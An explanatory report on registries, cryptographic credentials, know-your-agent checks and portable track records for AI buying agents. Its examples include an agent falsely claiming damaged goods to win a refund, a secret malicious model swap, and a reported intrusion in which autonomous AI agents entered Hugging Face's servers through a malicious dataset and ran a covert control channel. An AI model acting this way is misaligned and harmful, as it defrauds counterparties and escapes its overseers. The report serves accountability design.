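# Registries, credentials and portable track records for AI agents

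## What a portable track record is and what it needs

A portable track record is evidence of an AI agent's past conduct that a stranger can consult before dealing with the agent, whichever platform they meet on. An agent here is AI software that takes actions, such as buying or negotiating, with limited human involvement. People and companies already have such records in credit files, court registers and seller ratings. Since 2024, researchers, standards groups, payment networks and governments have proposed parts of an equivalent for agents: ways to name them, tie them to a responsible person or firm, vouch for them and record their behaviour.

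A hypothetical small pump manufacturer uses an agent to buy parts. On one online marketplace, the agent orders $18,000 worth of bearings, falsely reports that a third of them arrived cracked, and collects a $6,000 refund. The supplier complains, and the marketplace closes the account. The following week, the same agent opens an account on a different marketplace and asks a second supplier for valves on 30 days' credit. The manufacturer is the agent's principal, the party it acts for. It is also the operator, the party that runs the software, though an outside vendor could run it instead. The second supplier is the counterparty and has to decide whether to ship.

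That supplier could probably find out that the manufacturer exists and has a working bank account, and perhaps that the agent has permission to buy for it. None of this helps much, because the dispute over the bearings is recorded in the first marketplace's database, under an account name that has no meaning on the second. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), an early proposal to give AI systems individual IDs, describes a similar gap: the access tokens that online services issue to software usually identify a user or a device on one service, and cannot identify the same party on another.

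### Why later deals reward honesty

The bearings fraud earned the manufacturer $6,000. Suppose it expects 20 more deals with other suppliers, each worth $1,000 to it in profit. If all 20 suppliers hear about the bearings and refuse to trade, the fraud has cost $20,000 and honesty would have been the better business. If none of them hears, the fraud was free. For the cases in between, call the one-off gain from cheating g, the number of later deals n, the value of each deal v, and the chance that a given later supplier learns of the fraud p. Honesty pays when

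p × n × v > g

which here means that p has to exceed 30%. The sum leaves out lawsuits, scruples and the fact that money next year is worth less than money now, but it shows where the pressure comes from. The manufacturer need never meet the first supplier again. It only has to want to trade with others, and they have to know.

Economists made this argument about medieval merchants long before anyone made it about software. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) argues that reputation can keep traders honest even when any particular pair seldom meets, as long as members of the community know how others have behaved. It would be impractical for everyone in a large community to know this about everyone else, but the paper argues that an institution can make reputation work with far less information. Its example is the Champagne fairs, a hub of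 European trade in the thirteenth century, where, by the paper's account, private judges kept records of traders' behaviour.

The history is disputed. Edwards and Ogilvie (2012), in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, re-examined the evidence and concluded that public institutions, not private ones, enforced contracts at the fairs. The arithmetic above doesn't depend on who was right, but the fairs are weak evidence that a privately kept record can work without a court to back it.

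Online marketplaces later built a version of merchants' gossip. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2000) defined a reputation system as one that collects, distributes and aggregates feedback about participants' past behaviour, and noted that few of the people who write or read the ratings know one another. The first marketplace in the example may well run such a system, but its ratings apply only on its own site, so they give participants a reason to behave well only there.

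These incentives work on the people behind the agent. The agent has no use for $6,000, but the manufacturer does, and it can rewrite the agent's instructions or replace the agent. However, some bad conduct isn't deliberate. Chan and colleagues point out that two sessions of the same AI system can behave differently because of a user's instructions, a hijacking by an attacker or a malfunction. Incompetence is common too. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, describes an experiment in which the card network Visa told 22 agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Only 57% of the shopping trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. The threat of lost business does little about a fault that no one has noticed. A record still helps, because the next counterparty can see the fault and the operator can fix it.

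### Identity, authority and conduct

The second supplier needs to know who the agent is and who stands behind it (identity), what the principal has allowed it to do (authority), and how it has behaved in earlier deals (conduct). In the example, the problem is the agent's conduct. Its identity and authority check out, because the manufacturer is real and did tell the agent to buy valves.

A counterparty learns little about an AI agent from proof of its identity. One reason, given in *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), is that the same model can produce different outputs from the same input, so verifying what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do.

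Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) separate identity from authority in a design that came out of a workshop of 25 people from universities, AI labs, industry, and standards and regulatory bodies. An agent would first sign up with a registry, a shared list that links its identifier to a legal person. A separate profile would contain the models and other components behind the agent, the principal's identity, what the agent may do and who approved that, and extra fields that vary with the setting. They don't list a history of past dealings as a standard field, though the extra fields could hold one.

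Older identifiers divide the work similarly. An HTTPS certificate is a file that lets a browser confirm it has reached the real site at a given address and helps set up an encrypted connection, but a dishonest shop can also have a valid certificate. A licence plate means little to the person who reads it, but someone with access to the register can use it to trace the car to a legal person after a crash. Hadfield and colleagues compare their own scheme to licence plates. An aircraft's tail number, as Chan and colleagues note, leads to that aircraft's maintenance and incident history, which an operator or regulator can read before the next flight.

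The equivalent of a certificate would let the second supplier confirm the agent's identity. A plate would let it find the manufacturer after the bill for the valves had gone unpaid. The supplier would need something like a tail number to find out about the bearings beforehand.

### The five links

For news of the bearings to reach the second supplier in a usable form, five things have to hold at once.

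1. The agent needs a stable identifier, a unique string that refers to it and stays the same from one marketplace to the next. If the operator can drop a name with a bad record and bring the agent back under a fresh one, the record has nothing to attach to.
2. Somebody has to tie that identifier to a responsible party, in this case the manufacturer. Without the tie, the supplier has nobody to bill or sue, and the manufacturer can retire the agent and start another.
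3. Somebody has to write down truthfully what happened. The first supplier calls the refund a fraud, the manufacturer insists that the bearings were cracked, and a competitor could post a complaint about a deal that never took place.
4. The record has to get to the next counterparty, in a form that the counterparty can read and has some reason to believe. The first marketplace may not care to share its data with a rival.
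5. Somebody has to be able to correct the record. If the bearings really were cracked, the manufacturer needs a way to clear its name.

The following sections cover these links in turn. A weakness in one link matters more than it might seem, because the probabilities multiply. Suppose that the identifier, the tie, the record and the delivery each hold 70% of the time, independently of one another. News of the fraud then reaches a given later supplier about 24% of the time (0.7 to the fourth power), which is below the 30% in the manufacturer's calculation, so cheating is profitable again.

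Correcting mistakes in the record also matters, because mistaken bad marks reduce the business that honesty protects. If honest buyers also end up with a bad record some fraction q of the time, the condition becomes (p − q) × n × v > g. If one honest buyer in ten gets a bad mark by mistake, p has to exceed 40%.

### The cryptographic tools

A name alone is easy to fake because, as Chan and colleagues observe, any attacker can copy the name an AI system puts in a request. Public-key cryptography deals with this with a pair of long numbers, called keys, that a computer generates together. The agent's operator keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who asks. Software computes a digital signature from the message and the private key. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message, and the check fails if even one digit of the message has changed.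 Nobody can feasibly produce a fitting signature without the private key.

When a purchase order arrives with a valid signature, the second supplier knows that a holder of the private key signed exactly that order, but not yet who that holder is. If the operator copies the key to a thousand agents, the supplier can't tell from the signature which of them signed.

A certificate supplies the name. It is a statement that a public key belongs to a particular name, signed by an organisation that checked the match. On the web these organisations are called certificate authorities, and browsers come with a list of the ones they accept. The counterparty has to trust the authority but no longer needs to have met the agent.

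Signed statements can cover much more than names. An attestation is any digitally signed statement about an agent from a named issuer, and a credential is an attestation that the agent carries and presents. Verifiable credentials are a standard format for such statements from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). The issuer signs the claims, the holder stores them, and a counterparty can check the signature without asking the issuer about that deal. For example, the first marketplace could sign a statement that the agent had completed 200 orders and lost one dispute.

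The holder of a track record decides what to show, so an agent's operator will present the favorable statements and leave out the unfavorable ones. To find the unfavorable ones, the counterparty has to be able to look them up without the agent's help or insist on a complete set.

A decentralised identifier, another W3C standard, is a string that software can turn into a short document listing the owner's public keys. It suits a portable record because no marketplace has to issue it, so it still works after an account is closed. In many versions, the owner can also replace a stolen key and keep the same identifier. However, the lack of a required issuer usually means one person can create a thousand identifiers in an afternoon.

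A signature still passes verification after the issuer discovers that the statement was wrong or a thief takes the key. Issuers therefore need revocation, a way to cancel what they have signed. They can publish a list of cancelled statements and limit the damage by putting expiry dates on new ones. A counterparty that doesn't check the list may accept a credential that the issuer withdrew months ago.

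A public blockchain is a shared ledger that many independent computers keep copies of. Anyone can read it, anyone who pays the fee can add to it, and changing an old entry is extremely hard because the other computers would reject the change. No single company can quietly edit or shut down a registry kept on such a ledger. But the ledger preserves false entries as well as true ones. If the first supplier posts that the agent cheated, the ledger shows which key posted the complaint and when, but not whether the complaint is true. A later entry can contradict an earlier one but cannot erase it, so a manufacturer whose bearings really were cracked could respond to the complaint but not remove it.

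### How much agents buy in late 2026

AI agents that make purchases, like the one in the example, are still rare. Stripe, the payment company, recorded $20 million in orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026, according to New York Times reporting cited in Landymore's *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (2026). Stripe handled $40 billion in payments over the same stretch of 2025, so the agents' share was roughly 0.05%. But Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which draws on the fraud-prevention firm's own network of merchants, puts agent orders in the 2026 period at 197 times their level in the 2025 peak season. These figures cover consumer shopping, and purchasing by firms may look different.

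Some of the larger figures in circulation do not measure purchases by agents. For example, Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports a 91% rise in AI traffic to US retail sites, which counts people who clicked on a link.

How agents check out may matter more for track records than how much they spend. In the week of November 23, 80% of agent orders on Forter's network went through stores' ordinary web pages, where the agent fills in the forms as a shopper would, up from 15% in early September. The other 20% went through a protocol for agents. Much of the change came with Muse, a personal agent that Meta introduced in September, which now places about half of the agent orders Forter sees. Unless an agent on the ordinary pages signs its requests, it looks to the store much like any other automated browser, and the store may have no identifier to attach a record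 to.

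## Identifiers: what exactly is given a name

Deciding what an identifier should refer to is harder than generating a unique one. The pump manufacturer's buying agent consists of a model, some instructions, a memory of past deals and a few logins, all running on a rented server. The manufacturer could replace any of these or run a second copy of the whole agent. Whether last month's record still applies after such a change depends on which part the identifier refers to.

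### An ID for each session

Chan and colleagues define an ID as an identifier plus attributes. The attributes are any information linked to the identifier, such as who runs the system, its test results, safety certificates or past incidents. Without attributes, the identifier only distinguishes the system from others.

One proposal attaches the ID to an instance, which is roughly one user's chat session. Two people who use the same chatbot have two instances, and so does one person who opens a second chat. An ID this specific lets an investigator tell which session an attacker hijacked, so users of other sessions needn't share the blame.

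The trouble is that many sessions end before they have a history worth reading. Chan and colleagues expect an instance's own incidents to matter more for future agents that run for long periods. Meanwhile, an ID could link to incidents at broader levels:

- all instances whose instructions contain something harmful
- everything one user's instances have done
- incidents that involve one kind of counterparty, such as hospitals
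- one version of a system, or every version of it

In the bearings example, the second supplier would find nothing under a new session's identifier but might find the false refund under the user's. However, Chan and colleagues think attaching a user identifier may be appropriate only in high-stakes settings, because it reveals information about the user.

IDs can also link to each other. In one of their scenarios, a user's agent creates several sub-agents, possibly with different AI companies, and each sub-agent makes scam phone calls. If each sub-agent's ID links to the ID of the agent that created it (its ancestor), the police can trace a single call back to the person behind all of them. The same links help with some kinds of copying. When a user asks for a second version of an answer and continues both conversations, each branch gets its own ID and a link to their common ancestor. A saved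 session that the user reopens keeps its old ID, at least tentatively, because its earlier incidents may still help predict how it will behave.

A user can get around the links by pasting an old conversation into a new session. The company could compare a user's sessions for similarities, but Chan and colleagues consider this more invasive.

A counterparty also needs to know that an ID is genuine, and there are three ways it might not be. In tampering, an attacker changes the ID on its way to the counterparty, perhaps to delete an incident. In ID spoofing, the attacker makes up an ID and attributes it to a reputable issuer. In instance spoofing, the attacker uses a real ID for a different instance. Encrypted connections prevent most tampering, and the issuer's digital signature exposes a made-up ID. Instance spoofing is harder to prevent, because the issuer has to bind the ID cryptographically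 to what the instance sends. Even an ID that passes all these checks can be inaccurate. Chan and colleagues point out that OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 by April 2024 without updating the public document that described the system.

They recommend only that companies experiment with IDs where AI systems could do the most damage, such as in financial transactions and in contacting real people. A payment service could limit how often an agent without an ID makes requests, but it should still let the agent in. Otherwise, people who run their own agents, with no company to issue an ID, could be locked out or forced to become some company's customers.

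### What else could have the name

An identifier could refer to any of at least seven things, including a session. Each can change in some respects while its identifier stays the same, and most are easy to copy.

| The identifier names | What can change under the same identifier | What someone can copy |
|---|---|---|
| A model (one set of trained weights) | The instructions, the tools, the user and the purpose | The weights, onto any number of machines |
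| An instance (one session) | The conversation, including anything an attacker slips into it | The conversation, by pasting it into a new session |
| A persistent agent (an identity, memory and code that outlast any session) | The model, the server and the chat app; the memory also grows | All the files, including the identifier |
| A deployment (a configured service, such as one shop's assistant) | The instructions, the tools and often the model | The configuration, which can run many times at once |
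| A hardware device | All the software on it, and its owner | Usually not the key inside, though many agents can use one device |
| A wallet (a blockchain account that a private key controls) | The software and the person that use the key | The private key |
| An operator | Every agent it runs, as well as its staff and owners | Not the legal person, though it can set up subsidiaries |

The model is the most stable of these pieces of software. Its identity lasts until somebody retrains it, as Otsuka and colleagues note, but two companies that use the same weights share that identity. A track record attached to the model would therefore combine an honest buyer's deals and a fraudster's in one history, though it could still show that the model tends to order the wrong part.

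Otsuka and colleagues observe that the instructions, tools and credentials that make up a configured agent can all change, and that one configuration may run as thousands of processes at once. Cloud systems can tell these processes apart by giving each its own short-lived certificate.

Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, propose tracking the persistent agent. In their account, an agent remains the same agent as long as its identity file, memory and code have a documented line of descent and the people in charge authorise each change. The model, the server and the harness (the software that runs the model and connects it to tools) can all be replaced. They tested this by moving a working agent to another machine, switching it from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude and changing the chat app that people used to reach it. Its identity, memory, code version and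 list of past tasks all survived. They call this mechanical continuity and don't claim that the agent behaved the same afterwards.

This approach handles moving an agent more easily than copying it, because if someone copies the agent's folder to two servers, both copies contain the same identifier. Zhao and Zhao therefore allow only one copy at a time to act for the agent, and the software on the old server rejects new work once a move begins. This works for copies that follow the rule. Stopping a copy that ignores it and still has working passwords would take outside help, such as a service that cancels the passwords.

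An agent is distinct from its keys and wallets, though they are easy to confuse because the counterparty checks the key. *SoulAuth* (2026), a design for identifying people and long-lived AI agents, treats an agent that replaces its key as the same agent. A different agent can also use the same key, which matters just as much for a track record. ERC-8004, a blockchain standard covered in a later section, identifies an agent by a numbered token that can be transferred to a new owner.

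The last option is to name the operator. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law article, distinguishes thin identity, which links an agent's actions to a responsible human, from thick identity, which would pick out an agent with stable and coherent goals of its own. The article argues that the law will need both, because the human may be bankrupt, abroad or unable to foresee what the agent does. Thick identity is a demanding standard, and a supplier who wants to be paid for valves probably doesn't need it. But if a large company runs a careful purchasing agent and a careless one, a single record for the company would hide the difference.

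### One registry design, from chip to credential

Drake (2026), in *Agent Identity Registry System*, sets out a detailed scheme for naming persistent agents. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can post with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. This is an individual draft, meaning one person's proposal and not an IETF standard, and no IETF working group has adopted it. The current version dates from October 2026 and expires on April 30, 2027. Its label, "Experimental", is the status Drake is seeking.

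The design borrows from domain name registration. A single registry operator keeps the central database, and competing companies called registrars deal with the agents. In the strictest version, enrolment begins with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in many computers that stores keys and does not release them.

1. The agent sends the registrar a certificate for the chip, signed by the chip's manufacturer. The registrar checks the signature against a list of manufacturers it accepts. The chip is now the proposed anchor, the thing that ties the identity to the physical world.
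2. The registrar sends a challenge that only this chip can answer. During the exchange, the chip creates a second key for everyday signatures, and the registrar confirms that both keys are in the same chip.
3. The registrar computes a fingerprint of the anchor, a short string derived from the chip's original key. It asks the registry operator whether that fingerprint already belongs to another agent. If it does, enrolment stops.
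4. If it doesn't, the registry operator creates a record and draws a random permanent name, the canonical identifier. It looks like urn:aid:global:id-qkckh-xxtcw-cxbvp-gpskg. There are no vowels, so nobody can enrol thousands of agents in the hope of drawing a word worth selling. The operator never deletes the name or gives it to another agent.
5. To deal with a supplier, the agent signs a new challenge and the registrar issues a credential that contains the identifier and the type of anchor. Drake suggests that it should last about five minutes. The supplier looks up which registrar is responsible for that identifier, checks the credential and checks that the agent's own key signed the request. A thief who steals the credential without the key can't use it.

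An agent without a TPM can enrol with a physical security key, a secure area inside a phone or laptop processor, a virtual chip in the cloud or an ordinary software key. Only the TPM and the physical security key support the claim that each identity needs its own device, because a cloud company can create virtual chips at will. A server running a thousand agents normally has one TPM, so it supports only one identity of the strictest kind. A later section covers whether the price of extra hardware would deter an operator from discarding a name with a bad reputation.

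The anchor offers limited proof. Whoever holds the device can sign with it, and so can malicious software on the same machine. The credential also doesn't show which model the agent uses or how it behaves. Drake leaves reputation to separate services, which would file their records under the permanent identifier. If an agent's only device breaks and there's no backup, the identifier and its history remain in the registry, but the agent can no longer prove that they belong to it.

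Drake's claims have become more modest over the year. The April 2026 version had "Hardware-Anchored Identity" in its title and presented large-scale identity fraud as economically infeasible because a thousand identities would need a thousand devices. Drake first intended it to become a full standard, but had lowered the intended status to "Experimental" by the end of that month. The October title refers to "Durable Identity" instead, and the text distinguishes two benefits that the word "hardware" can conflate, which are making extra identities expensive and making keys hard to steal. A cloud company's virtual chip may make keys hard to steal without making extra identities expensive.

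The rules also changed between the April and October versions. The April version allowed several registries, and one device could obtain a different identity in each. The October version has a single registry for all real identities, which prevents this but makes everyone depend on one database. In April, an agent's operator or registrar could retire an identity. Now the request needs a signature from one of the agent's own active keys. The April record also had an optional field for the human operator's email address, but the October version keeps operators' contact details out of the central record. A supplier could therefore confirm that it's dealing with the same agent as last year without knowing whom to bill.

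Drake acknowledges that a dishonest registrar could also invent fingerprints for chips that don't exist, and the central database would accept them because nobody had used them before. The remedy is to audit registrars and remove the bad ones.

Practical experience is limited. Drake runs all three services listed as implementations: a registrar, an email service for agents and a chat platform for agents. The registrar still uses an older method to enrol TPMs, and Drake has tried the new one on four chips.

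An ordinary domain name is a simpler option. A company that owns a domain could name its purchasing agent as a subdomain, and computers on the internet can already look up such names. Drake rejects this for permanent records because domains expire, and a stranger who registers an expired domain could take over the old agent's reputation. A domain may also identify the wrong party. If a platform hosts agents for 10,000 customers under its own domain, the name leads to the platform, and only the platform's internal logs show which customer was responsible. SoulAuth cites another scheme, whose identifiers begin with "agent://" and don't depend on where the agent runs.

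### 500 good deals, a new model and ten copies

Suppose a furniture maker's buying agent has completed 500 deals without a dispute. If the deals are independent and carry the same risk of a dispute, a supplier can be 95% confident that the agent's true dispute rate is below about 0.6%, because an agent with that rate would complete 500 deals without a dispute only about one time in 20. The furniture maker then replaces the agent's model.

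The proposals disagree about whether an agent is still the same agent after its model changes. In Chan and colleagues' scheme, the part of the identifier that refers to the system should change when the model does. Zhao and Zhao consider it the same agent if its identity, memory and code carry over properly. Drake's registry doesn't record the model, so changing the model changes nothing in the registry.

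The supplier cares about what the agent will do next, and the old record is still some help with that. Say the old model caused disputes in 0.2% of deals, which fits a clean run of 500. The supplier thinks there's a 90% chance that the new model is equally good and a 10% chance that it has a flaw that causes disputes in 5% of deals. The expected dispute rate is then

0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.68%

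which is more than three times the old rate. Around 50 clean deals with the new model would bring the chance of a flaw down to about 1%. A stranger with no history, whom the supplier gives even odds of having the flaw, would need about 93. With these invented numbers, the old record roughly halves the probation period.

How much of the record should carry over to a new model also depends on what it measured. The furniture maker is mostly responsible for paying invoices on time, and a new model doesn't change who pays. Ordering the right hinges or spotting a fake discount depends much more on the model. A sensible record would credit the payments to the operator and the purchasing skill to a particular version of the agent. There is little direct evidence on how well skill carries over. The benchmark in *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) tests whether different models given the same identity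 package behave in line with it, but it doesn't follow one working agent through a change of model.

All this assumes that the supplier knows about the replacement. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) warns that a dishonest operator could register an agent, build a good reputation and then secretly swap in a malicious model. The 500 deals would then be worse than useless, because they would make the supplier less careful. The paper proposes tying the identifier to a fingerprint of the model and continuing to check the agent's behaviour against what that model should do. That might catch a crude swap. But an ordinary upgrade also changes the model, so operators would have to announce their upgrades, and a company that rents its model from a vendor may not know exactly when the vendor changes it.

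The furniture maker now makes ten copies of the upgraded agent. At first, the record predicts each copy's conduct as well as it predicted the original's, because the copies have the same model, memory and instructions. Their conduct then diverges as each one makes its own deals, and an attacker may hijack one and not the others. If each copy gets a new identifier and keeps the original's record, the market appears to contain ten agents with 500 good deals each, although only 500 deals took place in total.

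The copies could share one identifier instead. Drake allows an identity to have several devices, but adding them must not increase its reputation. The 500 deals then count once, and one copy's misconduct damages the reputation of all ten, which gives the furniture maker a reason to watch them. But a single hijacked copy could also shut the nine sound ones out of the market.

A shared name can also make fraud more profitable. In the bearings example, one fraud earned $6,000 and put at most $20,000 of future profit at risk. Ten copies that each commit the same fraud on the same afternoon earn $60,000 before any supplier has heard from another, while still risking at most $20,000. The fraud is then profitable even if every later supplier finds out. If the copies would also have done ten times as much honest business, they would be risking $200,000, and the ratio of gain to risk would be the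 same as before. The danger therefore comes from copies that appear shortly before the fraud. A supplier could protect itself if it could see how many deals were open under the name. Drake's registry doesn't require a central log of where agents present their identifiers, which is good for privacy but leaves the supplier unable to count those deals.

The most workable answer is probably to give each copy its own identifier with a link to the original, as Chan and colleagues do for branches of a conversation, and to store the record of the 500 deals once, under the original's identifier. A supplier could then see that copy seven has made four deals of its own and comes from an agent that made 500 under an older model. The furniture maker would be responsible for misbehavior by any of the ten copies. But the links depend on someone reporting the copies, and an operator that planned to misuse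 copies would have no reason to report them.

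## Know-your-agent checks: tying an agent to a responsible party

An identifier can persist when an agent's model changes and still not show the valve supplier whom to bill. In a know-your-agent (KYA) check, the supplier, or a company it hires, tries to establish who runs the agent, for whom it acts, what that principal allowed it to do, and whether the permission still stands. For the pump manufacturer's agent, the check might show that the manufacturer runs the agent and is also its principal, that the agent may buy up to $10,000 of valves a month, and that this permission was still valid this morning.

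Responsibility won't always be this easy to trace. If the manufacturer rents the agent, the operator is a software vendor that has never heard of the supplier. The employee who approved the purchases may have since left the company.

Know-your-agent (KYA) checks are named after the know-your-customer (KYC) checks that banks run. A bank verifies who a new customer is and, if the customer is a company, who owns it. It then watches the account for unusual transactions. PYMNTS's *Why It's Time to Know Your Agent* (2026) reports on an article that builds on this model, written by Johnny Ayers, who heads the identity company Socure. Ayers wants a KYA framework to establish who and what the agent is, confirm what it may do, hold it accountable for every action and monitor its behaviour against approved limits.

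But a bank mostly checks people who will be its customers for years, and it can take days to do it. The supplier is dealing with somebody else's software, which may turn up only once and need an answer in seconds. The supplier is more like a bank clerk when a stranger arrives with a power of attorney. The clerk has to decide whether the document is genuine, whether it covers this withdrawal and whether the account holder has since cancelled it. Banks must also run KYC checks by law, whereas the KYA schemes in this section are voluntary.

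"Know your agent" also refers to several different things. Autheo's *KYA Know Your Agent* describes a product that covers identity and delegated authority, with reputation scoring still in development. Vouched, an identity verification company, sells another product called KYA and started an open specification called KYA-OS. Loosemore's *Know Your Agent* (2026), a briefing for leaders of public services and established businesses, uses the term for a practice and stresses that it is neither a detector nor a single product. Card networks have their own checks and rules, which a later section covers. A buyer that has "passed KYA" may therefore have shown who it is, what it is allowed to do, or both, but the check did not necessarily cover its earlier deals.

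### From a login to a limited permission

The permission is the newer part of the check. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose building it from OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, two protocols that many websites already use for logins and for sharing data. OAuth lets an online calendar read a traveller's itinerary from an airline, for example, without learning the traveller's airline password. In the valve example, their design would work like this:

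1. The manufacturer's purchasing manager logs in to an identity provider, which could be Google or the company's own login system. The provider signs an ID token, a short digital statement about who the manager is.
2. The manager registers the agent with the same provider. A second token describes the agent and can include its known limitations. A vendor could do this step automatically whenever a customer creates an agent.
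3. The manager signs a third token, the delegation token, which refers to the other two. It sets out what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where a supplier can check whether the manager has cancelled it.
4. The agent presents the tokens with its order. The supplier checks the signatures, confirms that the tokens belong together, compares the order with the limits and looks for a cancellation.

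Step 3 depends on limits that a computer can apply. An instruction such as "Buy valves if the price is reasonable" is hard to enforce, because the supplier's software and the agent may apply different standards of what is reasonable. South and colleagues suggest that an AI model translate such instructions into formal rules, which the person then reviews. They prefer restricting what the agent can access (accounts, folders, websites) to describing every task it may do, because ordinary software can enforce a restriction on a folder even after an attacker has tricked the agent.

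Formal rules get long, though, and they differ from one system to the next. The person reviewing them can miss a mistake in the translation. A system could instead ask for approval whenever a case is unclear, but people who get too many requests start approving them without reading them.

The design is also only as reliable as the login in step 1. South and colleagues allow the human to be identified by an email account, which would show that someone controls the address but not that a pump manufacturer exists. A login also doesn't show that the purchasing manager is authorised to spend the company's money. *Provable Authority* (2026) addresses this second problem by checking agents against the same record that an organisation keeps of what its human staff may approve, and repeating the check at each use.

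*Provable Authority* also addresses a problem that signed limits alone don't solve. Suppose the agent has a limit of $10,000 and sends each of two suppliers an $8,000 order in the same second. Each supplier sees a valid permission and an order within the limit, but the manufacturer owes $16,000. The protocol prevents this by reserving each amount against a shared total before it issues a single-use credential for the purchase.

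A supplier has to enforce any limits that apply to its own system, and a supplier that is keen to sell may not look closely. The identity provider can also see which services the agent visits and build a profile of its principal. South and colleagues note that W3C verifiable credentials would reduce this tracking, because a service can check them without going through one central provider. However, companies would have to rebuild features such as cancellation that OpenID Connect already has.

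### KYA-OS and chains of permission

KYA-OS uses verifiable credentials. Vouched began work on it in spring 2025 as an addition to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to tools and services. In March 2026, Vouched donated the specification to the Decentralized Identity Foundation (DIF), a standards group, which announced the current name that April in *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026). According to Vouched, version 1.0.0 followed about four months after the donation.

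In *Why We Brought KYA-OS (formerly MCP-I) to DIF*, Vouched employees Keisner and Hobbs compare the scheme to a power of attorney in a property sale. The title company has never met the attorney, but the notarised document names the principal and sets out what the attorney may do. Under KYA-OS, an agent presents its own decentralised identifier, a credential about the user and a credential containing the permission. Keisner and Hobbs write that KYA-OS also addresses whether the agent has a track record of behaving as it claims to. But none of the three proofs is a history of past deals, and the two leave each service to apply its own risk policy and reputation signals.

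If the agent contacts the supplier's server without permission, the server can reply with a signed link to a consent page. Once the purchasing manager has read and approved what the agent is asking for, the server's authorisation service issues the credential and the agent tries again. As in Drake's registry, the agent also has to sign each request with its own key.

An agent may then delegate part of its task to another agent. The manufacturer's buying agent, with its $10,000 limit, could give a specialist agent permission to spend $2,000 on seals. This creates a delegation chain, in which each agent may narrow the permission it passes on but never widen it. The supplier checks every link back to the start, and cancelling one link cancels everything after it. *Agent Delegation Profile* (2026), an Internet-Draft posted with the IETF, argues that existing OAuth mechanisms don't guarantee such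 checks from end to end.

*Delegated Authority Evaluations* (Zagidulin and Caballero, 2026), a draft from a working group of the Decentralized Identity Foundation, explains that without delegation chains, people paste their own access token into the agent's instructions. The logs then record every action as the human's, and nobody can revoke the agent's access without also revoking the human's. Zagidulin and Caballero don't recommend banning agents from passing on permissions, because an agent can get around a ban by sharing its key or forwarding requests, which only hides the delegation.

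The draft also finds a problem with KYA-OS that affects track records. The supplier's software is supposed to work out the "Responsible Party" from whoever issued the first credential in the chain, and reputation attaches to that party. One part of the specification defines this party as the person or organisation accountable for the agent, but another part requires the first issuer to be the owner of the service the agent wants to use, if the chain names an owner. When the manufacturer's agent uses the supplier's server, those are different parties. Under the second rule, the chain leads back to the supplier, so a complaint the supplier makes about the bearings could end up on its own record.

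Vouched's product lags behind the specification. The company's documentation page *Identity, Delegation & Proofs* says that the product checks only a single link in a delegation chain, and that customers shouldn't yet rely on cancellations passing down the chain. The specialist agent buying seals would have to wait until the product supports longer chains, or get its permission directly from the manufacturer.

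### A pseudonym with a legal person behind it

A manufacturer buying valves may not want every supplier to know who it is. A supplier that recognises the name could guess how urgently the manufacturer needs the valves, and two suppliers that share information could work out what it is building. The workshop that Hadfield and colleagues describe, held on August 8 and 9, 2026, produced a design that keeps the agent legally tied to the manufacturer but hides the manufacturer's name.

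The manufacturer would register the agent with a third-party registry and prove that it accepts responsibility for the agent. The registry would issue pairwise pseudonyms, which are different identifiers for each counterparty. The bearings supplier might know the agent as 4471 and the valve supplier might know it as 9028. Only the registry could trace both numbers to the manufacturer.

A supplier could then choose how much to check. For a $40 order, it might ignore identity. For a larger order, it could ask the registry only whether the pseudonym is real, and for an order on credit, it could ask for parts of the agent's profile, such as who approved its spending. Hadfield and colleagues would let the agent permit or refuse these queries, so a supplier that was refused would have to decide whether to trade anyway. They also want stricter requirements for opening a bank account, renting AI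 chips or making biological materials than for everyday dealings.

A neutral third party could hold sensitive details in escrow and release some or all of them only through due legal process after an agent has caused harm. If the manufacturer didn't pay for its valves, the supplier could use that process to learn the manufacturer's name. Hadfield and colleagues think industry could start with existing standards, without a new law or government body.

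The design is much more useful for finding someone to hold responsible than for warning the next counterparty. The valve supplier can't connect 9028 with the bearings dispute under 4471, and the agent's profile doesn't have to mention the dispute. A later section discusses how pseudonyms affect portable records. The registry would also be sensitive, because its operator could learn who deals with whom. South and colleagues raise a similar concern about identity providers.

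### The Hugging Face break-in

Hadfield and colleagues illustrate why attribution matters with an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. AI agents entered its servers on July 9, 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026). A week later, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous agent system had carried out the entire intrusion. The company had a log of more than 17,000 events, and its own AI tools had reconstructed the timeline in hours, but it still didn't know which model was behind the attack.

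OpenAI announced on July 21 that its models were responsible for the intrusion at Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, and after the announcement its chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. The public learned who was responsible 12 days after the break-in, and this was a fairly easy case because the responsible party was a large company that came forward. Hadfield and colleagues worry more about an operator that hides its involvement, or an agent that runs on poorly monitored machines with no human principal.

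It's less clear that agent IDs would have helped here. The agents got in through a malicious dataset that exploited flaws in Hugging Face's software, and an intruder has no reason to present a credential. But they also ran their control channel on public services. If those services had required an agent ID to open an account, investigators might have been able to trace the agents through a registry, though the agents could have avoided this requirement by using stolen accounts.

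### Where the checks fail

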